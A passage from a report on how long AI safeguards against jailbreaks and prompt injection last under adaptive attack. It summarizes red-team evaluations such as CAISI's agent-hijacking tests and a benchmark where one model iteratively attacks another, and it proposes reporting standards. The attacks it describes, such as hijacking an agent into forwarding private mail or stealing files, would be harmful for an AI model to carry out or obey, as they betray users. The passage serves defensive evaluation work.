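Littlewood and Strigini had derived the same formula for software tests in 1993. They used it to show that testing could not establish a median life of a billion hours, because without strong prior beliefs the test would have to last that long. For the filter that survived 3,000 hours, the formula gives an even chance of surviving 3,000 more. This middle estimate is more than four times the 693-hour minimum because the minimum is deliberately pessimistic.

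The rule fails when few people have been attacking. Suppose an obscure product has gone three years without a break, but people have spent a total of only 30 hours trying to break it. We would expect it to last another three years based on calendar time, but only another 30 hours of attempts based on effort. If the product becomes popular and attackers put in a combined 100 hours a day, they will reach 30 hours of attempts in about seven hours.

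The Lindy effect also fails when attackers' effort grows exponentially. Surviving as long again, measured in effort, means surviving until attackers have doubled the total work they have ever done. If their effort doubles every 120 days, that total eventually doubles about every 120 days too. So a defense that has survived five years of such growth has an even chance of surviving roughly another 120 days, not another five years. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically, showing that the Lindy effect can persist if the hazard rate rises as a power of time but disappears if it rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

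Critics doubt that age alone can support any prediction. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) argues that Gott's principle, that we are not observing at a special moment, doesn't justify his forecasts. Ord is more sympathetic but notes that the estimate can be right on average and still very inaccurate. Gott's 95% range for remaining lifetime runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For an eight-month-old defense, that is six days to 26 years.

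A known survival curve usually gives a better estimate than the as-long-again rule. If BUSBY had found a flaw a month ago, the rule would give the exploit another month, while RAND's curve suggests about five years. For a flaw found five years ago, the two happen to roughly agree, with the rule giving another five years and the curve about four and a half.

### Adding repair

So far we have assumed that the defense stays the same while attackers work on it. But many defenders fix weaknesses as they find them, and the half-life then depends on how much each fix covers.

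Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how long repairs take. Imagine a system that is vulnerable to 100 different attacks. In each round, a tester picks one of the 100 at random, and if it still works, the developer fixes it. The first round always finds a working attack. When only one is left, the tester has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, so finding it takes 100 rounds on average. The expected total is

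100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 rounds.

If the attacks belong to ten families of ten, and each fix stops a whole family, the same calculation with ten in place of 100 gives about 29 rounds.

The last few attacks take most of that time. With individual fixes, the developer needs about 69 rounds to fix half of the attacks and another 450 to fix the rest. With family-wide fixes, half are fixed after six or seven rounds. This fits how repairs went in several of the cases. A classifier trained on one reported jailbreak removes one attack, while one that reads the question together with the answer removes a family of disguised attacks.

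The example depends on the families being the same size. If nine families had 11 attacks each and the tenth had only one, finding that one would take 100 rounds on average, however well the other fixes worked. Real weaknesses are usually unequal. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The developers had already fixed the faults that showed up often, so each further improvement took longer.

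Majumdar and Chavan prove that a developer will eventually fix every attack in a finite set, but only under three conditions. Testing must always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, each fix must work, and later updates must not undo earlier fixes. The second condition can be relaxed, but if a family-wide fix works only half the time, the 29 rounds become about 59. The third is harder to meet with language models, because further training can weaken a model's existing protections.

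The set of attacks may also keep growing, for example when a developer lets a model read longer texts or use new tools. In that case, even if the developer eventually fixes each attack, there may always be at least one that still works, which is all an attacker needs.

The paper also asks when attackers would give up. It treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of protection and the attacker sees it before deciding how hard to try. Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, and *μ* the rate at which the defender ends a successful attack. Let *v* be what the attacker earns per unit of time inside, *r* how quickly a unit of effort finds the flaw, and *c* what that effort costs. A rational attacker doesn't bother if

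*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Finding flaws early and repairing break-ins quickly can therefore substitute for each other. In the paper's standard example, *m*, *μ*, *r* and *c* are all 1 and *v* is 4, so the attacker tries to break in and succeeds 50% of the time. If cheaper AI labor halved the attacker's cost, the chance of a break-in would rise to 65%. If the same labor also doubled how fast the defender found flaws, the chance would return to 50%.

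These numbers are only illustrations, since Majumdar and Chavan didn't base them on data about real attacks. They also assume that the attacker knows how good the defense is and cares only about profit. These assumptions fit a criminal gang better than a researcher, and researchers made many of the recorded breaks.

### When one defense weakens gradually

All of these methods estimate when a defense breaks. Estimating its half-life requires measuring the same defense repeatedly against current attacks, so a single average, such as the area under time, isn't enough.

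Two measurements aren't enough either. Suppose a new filter blocks 50 points more than the old one at release and 30 points more after four months. If all of the gain is temporary and shrinks exponentially, the half-life is 5.4 months. But if 20 of the 50 points are permanent, the filter takes 6.5 months to lose half its gain, and never loses more than 30 points. A third measurement at twelve months would help distinguish these cases, since the gain would be about 11 points in the first and 21 in the second.

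### Choosing a method and scoring the forecast

The right method depends mostly on what somebody has recorded.

| Available data | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of attack on one defense, no breaks | Hazard rate of at most 3/*n* | Assumes attackers don't learn |
| The same, with reason to expect learning | Weibull curve with several shapes | The shape is a guess |
| Effort or labor prices over time | Convert hours into days with a growth rate | Growth may not continue |
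| Several similar defenses, some unbroken | Kaplan–Meier curve | Depends on the comparison group |
| Effort survived so far, nothing else | As long again, in effort | Very wide range |
| A log of weaknesses found and fixed | Repair model | Families are hard to define |
| Repeated block rates for one defense | Decay curve with a permanent part | Needs at least three measurements |

A calendar date with no record of effort doesn't appear in the table, because none of these methods can do much with it.

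Different methods can give very different answers for the same defense. The filter that survived 3,000 hours has an 86% chance of surviving another 500 under the as-long-again rule, 61% under the highest constant hazard rate that the test allows, and 34% under the Weibull curve with a shape of 2 at the same cutoff. The last two are pessimistic limits rather than best guesses, but a cautious person might well use them as forecasts.

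We could score the three methods' forecasts to find out which works best. Suppose 20 similar filters each survive 3,000 hours of testing, red teams then spend another 500 hours on each, and 16 survive. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for a break), so lower is better. The as-long-again rule would score 0.16, the constant rate 0.20 and the Weibull curve 0.37. If only eight filters survived, the Weibull curve would do best.

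To make such a forecast fair, the forecaster has to specify the version of the defense, what counts as a break, the kind of attacker, and how many hours the attacker will work. The forecaster should also state that the forecast is void if nobody puts in those hours, since otherwise forecasters could score well by predicting that neglected defenses will survive.

A forecast of when a defense will fail works best as two forecasts, one of how much skilled attack it can survive and one of how soon attackers will put in that effort. For example, a forecaster might give a filter a 70% chance of surviving its next 500 hours of skilled attack, and give attackers an 80% chance of putting in those hours by June. If the filter falls in March, scoring the two forecasts separately shows whether the forecaster overestimated the filter or underestimated how quickly attackers would put in the hours.

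## How evaluations should report robustness that may come from novelty

Suppose a company adds a new filter to its email assistant and announces only that attacks now succeed 2% of the time. Nobody outside the company can estimate the half-life of the filter's advantage from that figure, because the company hasn't said how old the attacks were or how long the testers worked on them.

### What a report should contain

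To judge how long the protection will last, a reader needs:

- separate success rates for static attacks, for attacks transferred from other systems, and for attacks adapted to this defense
- the success rate at several levels of effort, in skilled hours, queries or computing cost
- what the attackers knew about the defense and what feedback they got
- the age of the attacks compared with the age of the defense
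- the results of equal effort against the old configuration
- the date, the version, and the events that should lead to a new test.

The comparison with the old configuration shows how much of any rise in attack success comes from the defense losing the advantage of being new, and how much comes from better attacks.

The invented company could fill in the gaps with three more tests. Its 2% figure came from saved attacks that were all older than the new filter. They achieved four of the 200 harmful goals on the company's list, which includes goals such as forwarding a user's private mail to a stranger. The company could run the same attacks on its old filter. It could also try attacks that other people recently built for a rival's product. Finally, it could give two equally skilled teams the designs of both filters and have each team spend 400 hours attacking one of them.

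| Attacks | Goals achieved, new filter | Goals achieved, old filter | New filter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (saved) | 2% | 42% | 40 points |
| Transferred from a rival's product | 12% | 44% | 32 points |
| Adaptive, after 20 hours | 10% | 46% | 36 points |
| Adaptive, after 100 hours | 24% | 54% | 30 points |
| Adaptive, after 400 hours | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

The new filter's lead falls from 40 points to 20, so about half of it was novelty advantage. The share may be larger, since the gap was still closing when the test ended. The decay half-life is about 400 hours of effort.

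With 200 goals, chance could shift the lead measured in each adaptive test by about ten points either way. If the true leads were ten points smaller, the new filter would have lost half its lead after 100 hours. If they were ten points larger, it would still have led by 30 points after 400 hours. The lead fell by ten points as the hours quadrupled from 100 to 400, so at that pace the larger lead would fall to 20 points after 1,600 hours.

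To convert hours into days, the company estimates from blocked attempts that outsiders put in a total of five skilled hours a day. It can then replace "2% attack success" with this:

> On June 12, testers who knew the new filter's design achieved 40% of 200 harmful goals against it after 400 hours of work, compared with 60% against the old filter after the same amount of work. Saved attacks that predate the new filter achieved 2% against the new filter and 42% against the old one. We expect the new filter to lose half its lead after about 400 hours of skilled attack (range 100 to 1,600), or 80 days at five hours a day (range 20 to 320). We will retest by July 2, or sooner if we change the model or filter, give the assistant new tools, see attack attempts double, or learn of a published attack.

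July 2 is 20 days after the test, which is the short end of the range. The estimate in days assumes that outsiders are as skilled as the testers and share what they learn. If the outsiders work separately, the filter will last longer.

### Newly built attacks on a Claude model

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which separated old attacks from new ones. It covers prompt injection against AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email. The institute tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues later used.

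The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's staff and British red-teamers then built attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on the others, so the attacks couldn't succeed just by fitting the tasks they were developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so an attacker might not need to know much about where an agent is running.

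It is harder to tell how much of the 70-point increase was lost novelty advantage, because CAISI gives no result for equal effort against the older Sonnet. The newer model's whole lead was temporary if new attacks would also have reached 81% against the older one, but some of it was real if they would have reached 100%.

The institute also repeated attacks 25 times on five harmful tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so attacks on some tasks must have failed almost every time. The tasks also ranged in seriousness from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the average.

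### What further rounds add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark that measures how attack success grows when the attacker can learn from its failures. One language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker tries to get a weak paper accepted by writing the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

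Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly different 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

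A developer who stopped after one round would have reported almost perfect security for all three models. GPT-5.4 looked slightly safer than Opus after ten rounds and slightly less safe after 15, although chance could explain both differences. The attacks' success rate was still rising at round 15, when Jain and colleagues stopped to save on computing costs.

Learning seems to matter more than the number of tries. In three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't see them won none, even though both groups had 15 tries.

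The benchmark also shows why reports should list transferred attacks separately. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks without changes. The messages worked 67% of the time on the model they had beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72% of the time, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time.

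The measured success rate also depends on the attacker. Opus won 17% of its contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%, so a developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have reported a much lower rate. Jain and colleagues point out that models sometimes refuse to write attacks, which human attackers would not do. Most combinations of scenario and models had only five contests, so the totals are more reliable than the results for single scenarios.

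More rounds don't always help the attacker this much. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tried to jailbreak two leading models. Static attacks such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that revised their requests after a refusal, but those attackers usually succeeded within one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. A developer has to measure how the success rate changes with effort, because it can level off after two tries or still be rising after 15.

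### What developers published in 2026

Developers publish many of their test results in the system cards that accompany new models, and some cards now include several of the items a reader needs. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding setting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

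Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, includes a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% with 15, compared with 0.6% and 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks from public contests, picking ones that worked on many models.

Anthropic explains that models which took part in those contests usually do worse on the benchmark because people tailored many of the attacks to them, so it leaves these models out of its comparison. This is fairer to the older models, but it means the 1.0% result covers only attacks transferred from other models. If contestants target Fable 5.1 next, its score could get worse without any change to the model.

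The same card has some adaptive tests, though they cover cyberattacks rather than prompt injection. In one, an AI attacker could send up to 400 messages, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and go back to try a different approach. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Readers need this kind of equal-effort comparison. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that supports a lower bound of only 17 hours on the half-life.

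OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers collected those jailbreaks on Sol or earlier models, some of the gain may be novelty advantage. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. If it ran the new attacks on Sol too and published the two sets of results separately, readers could see how much of the gain holds against new attacks.

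### From red-team hours to risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. They first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then describe the safeguards, including how they will keep them effective. Next, they gather evidence, partly from outsiders, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. Planning reassessments matters most for novelty, because it treats a good result at release as temporary. None of the steps calls for attacking the old safeguards with equal effort, so a developer could follow all five without learning how much of an improvement came from novelty.

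A developer can present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model being unable to do serious harm from those that rely on safeguards. Only a case that relies on safeguards can fail because attackers adapt.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of work. It adds time for the accounts a real attacker would lose to bans. The resulting curve shows how much time the safeguards add for an attacker.

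Suppose a novice needs answers to *r* requests and would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra days needed to get *r* answers past the safeguards. If *p* is the chance of causing the harm after a given time, then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

If a novice needs 100 answers at ten a day, the project takes ten days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 40 days as they would have had after ten. The developer then estimates how many people would keep going for 40 days, and uses that to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the expected harm.

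This estimate goes out of date as attackers learn, so the red team keeps working after release. It also looks for new jailbreaks online and on black markets. If the results suggest that risk will rise above a limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. Risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed a long time to carry out their plans. The three-month figure comes from example numbers in what the researchers call a toy model. The researchers also assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't change how many people try to cause harm, but a well-publicized one might attract more.

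### Objections to reporting this way

Adaptive tests are hard to compare because each uses different attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defenses. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat a test on the same version. The language models that judge answers also make mistakes, and a developer could use the same judge as a filter, which would give its defense a perfect score without making it secure.

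These are good reasons to keep static tests, which run the same attacks against every system, but not to drop adaptive ones. Comparing old and new configurations also avoids much of the problem if the same testers attack both and the same judge grades both. The testers should still split their time so that they don't learn on one configuration and apply the lessons to the other.

Publishing the results of adaptive tests may help attackers. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the success rates, the hours the attacks took and the general type of attack, while giving the working attacks only to people who can fix or check the defense. UK AISI similarly suggests that developers share their full reasoning with trusted outsiders and consider publishing a redacted version. Some risk remains, because attackers who read that a filter was broken after 30 hours learn that 30 hours may be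 enough. But they can also learn this by attacking the filter themselves, which most customers can't do.

Some people object that tests with unlimited budgets, like those of Nasr and colleagues, exaggerate the threat to buyers such as a small business choosing an email filter. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly pessimistic tests could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If the report gives results at several levels of effort, the small business can look at the 20-hour row and a bank can look at the 400-hour row. Buyers should still allow for attacks requiring less effort over time.

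A temporary advantage can also be worth paying for. Suppose the invented filter initially prevents $1,000 of losses a day beyond what the old one prevented, and this benefit shrinks exponentially. The total benefit is then

$1,000 × half-life in days / 0.693.

That comes to about $115,000 with a half-life of 80 days, about $29,000 with 20 days, and about $462,000 with 320 days. At a price of $50,000, the filter would pay for itself only if the half-life is longer than about 35 days. The company may well be right to buy it, but the 2% figure alone can't justify the purchase.

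### When a decision can rely on delay

A company can rely on a temporary defense if it would notice a break and respond before the break did serious harm. Suppose engineers find a flaw in the email assistant and need ten days to patch it. At five hours a day, outsiders will put in 50 hours of work by then. In the invented test, attackers had achieved 10% of their goals after 20 hours and 24% after 100, compared with roughly half on the old filter. The new filter would help considerably while the engineers work, especially if the company also switches off the assistant's riskiest actions.

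Delay is also useful during development. In 2025 the UK institute looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the institute tried again. According to OpenAI, the teams met about once a week. A safeguard that lasts only a few weeks can be good enough at that stage, because the developer can repair each break before the public has access.

Delay isn't enough when the harm happens quickly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause a disaster within days, and they leave that problem open. Delay also isn't enough when a break can stay secret for years, because the company won't know when to respond. Many of the exploits in RAND's collection stayed secret that long.

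A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on delay either, because it can't patch downloaded copies. Delay also isn't enough for information that stays sensitive. If a filter protects medical records for six months and then fails, an attacker can steal records that may matter to patients for decades.

Anyone who relies on delay should plan around the short end of the range. If the patch for the email assistant took 30 days instead of ten, the filter might lose half its lead before the patch was ready, because the estimate is 80 days but the range starts at 20.
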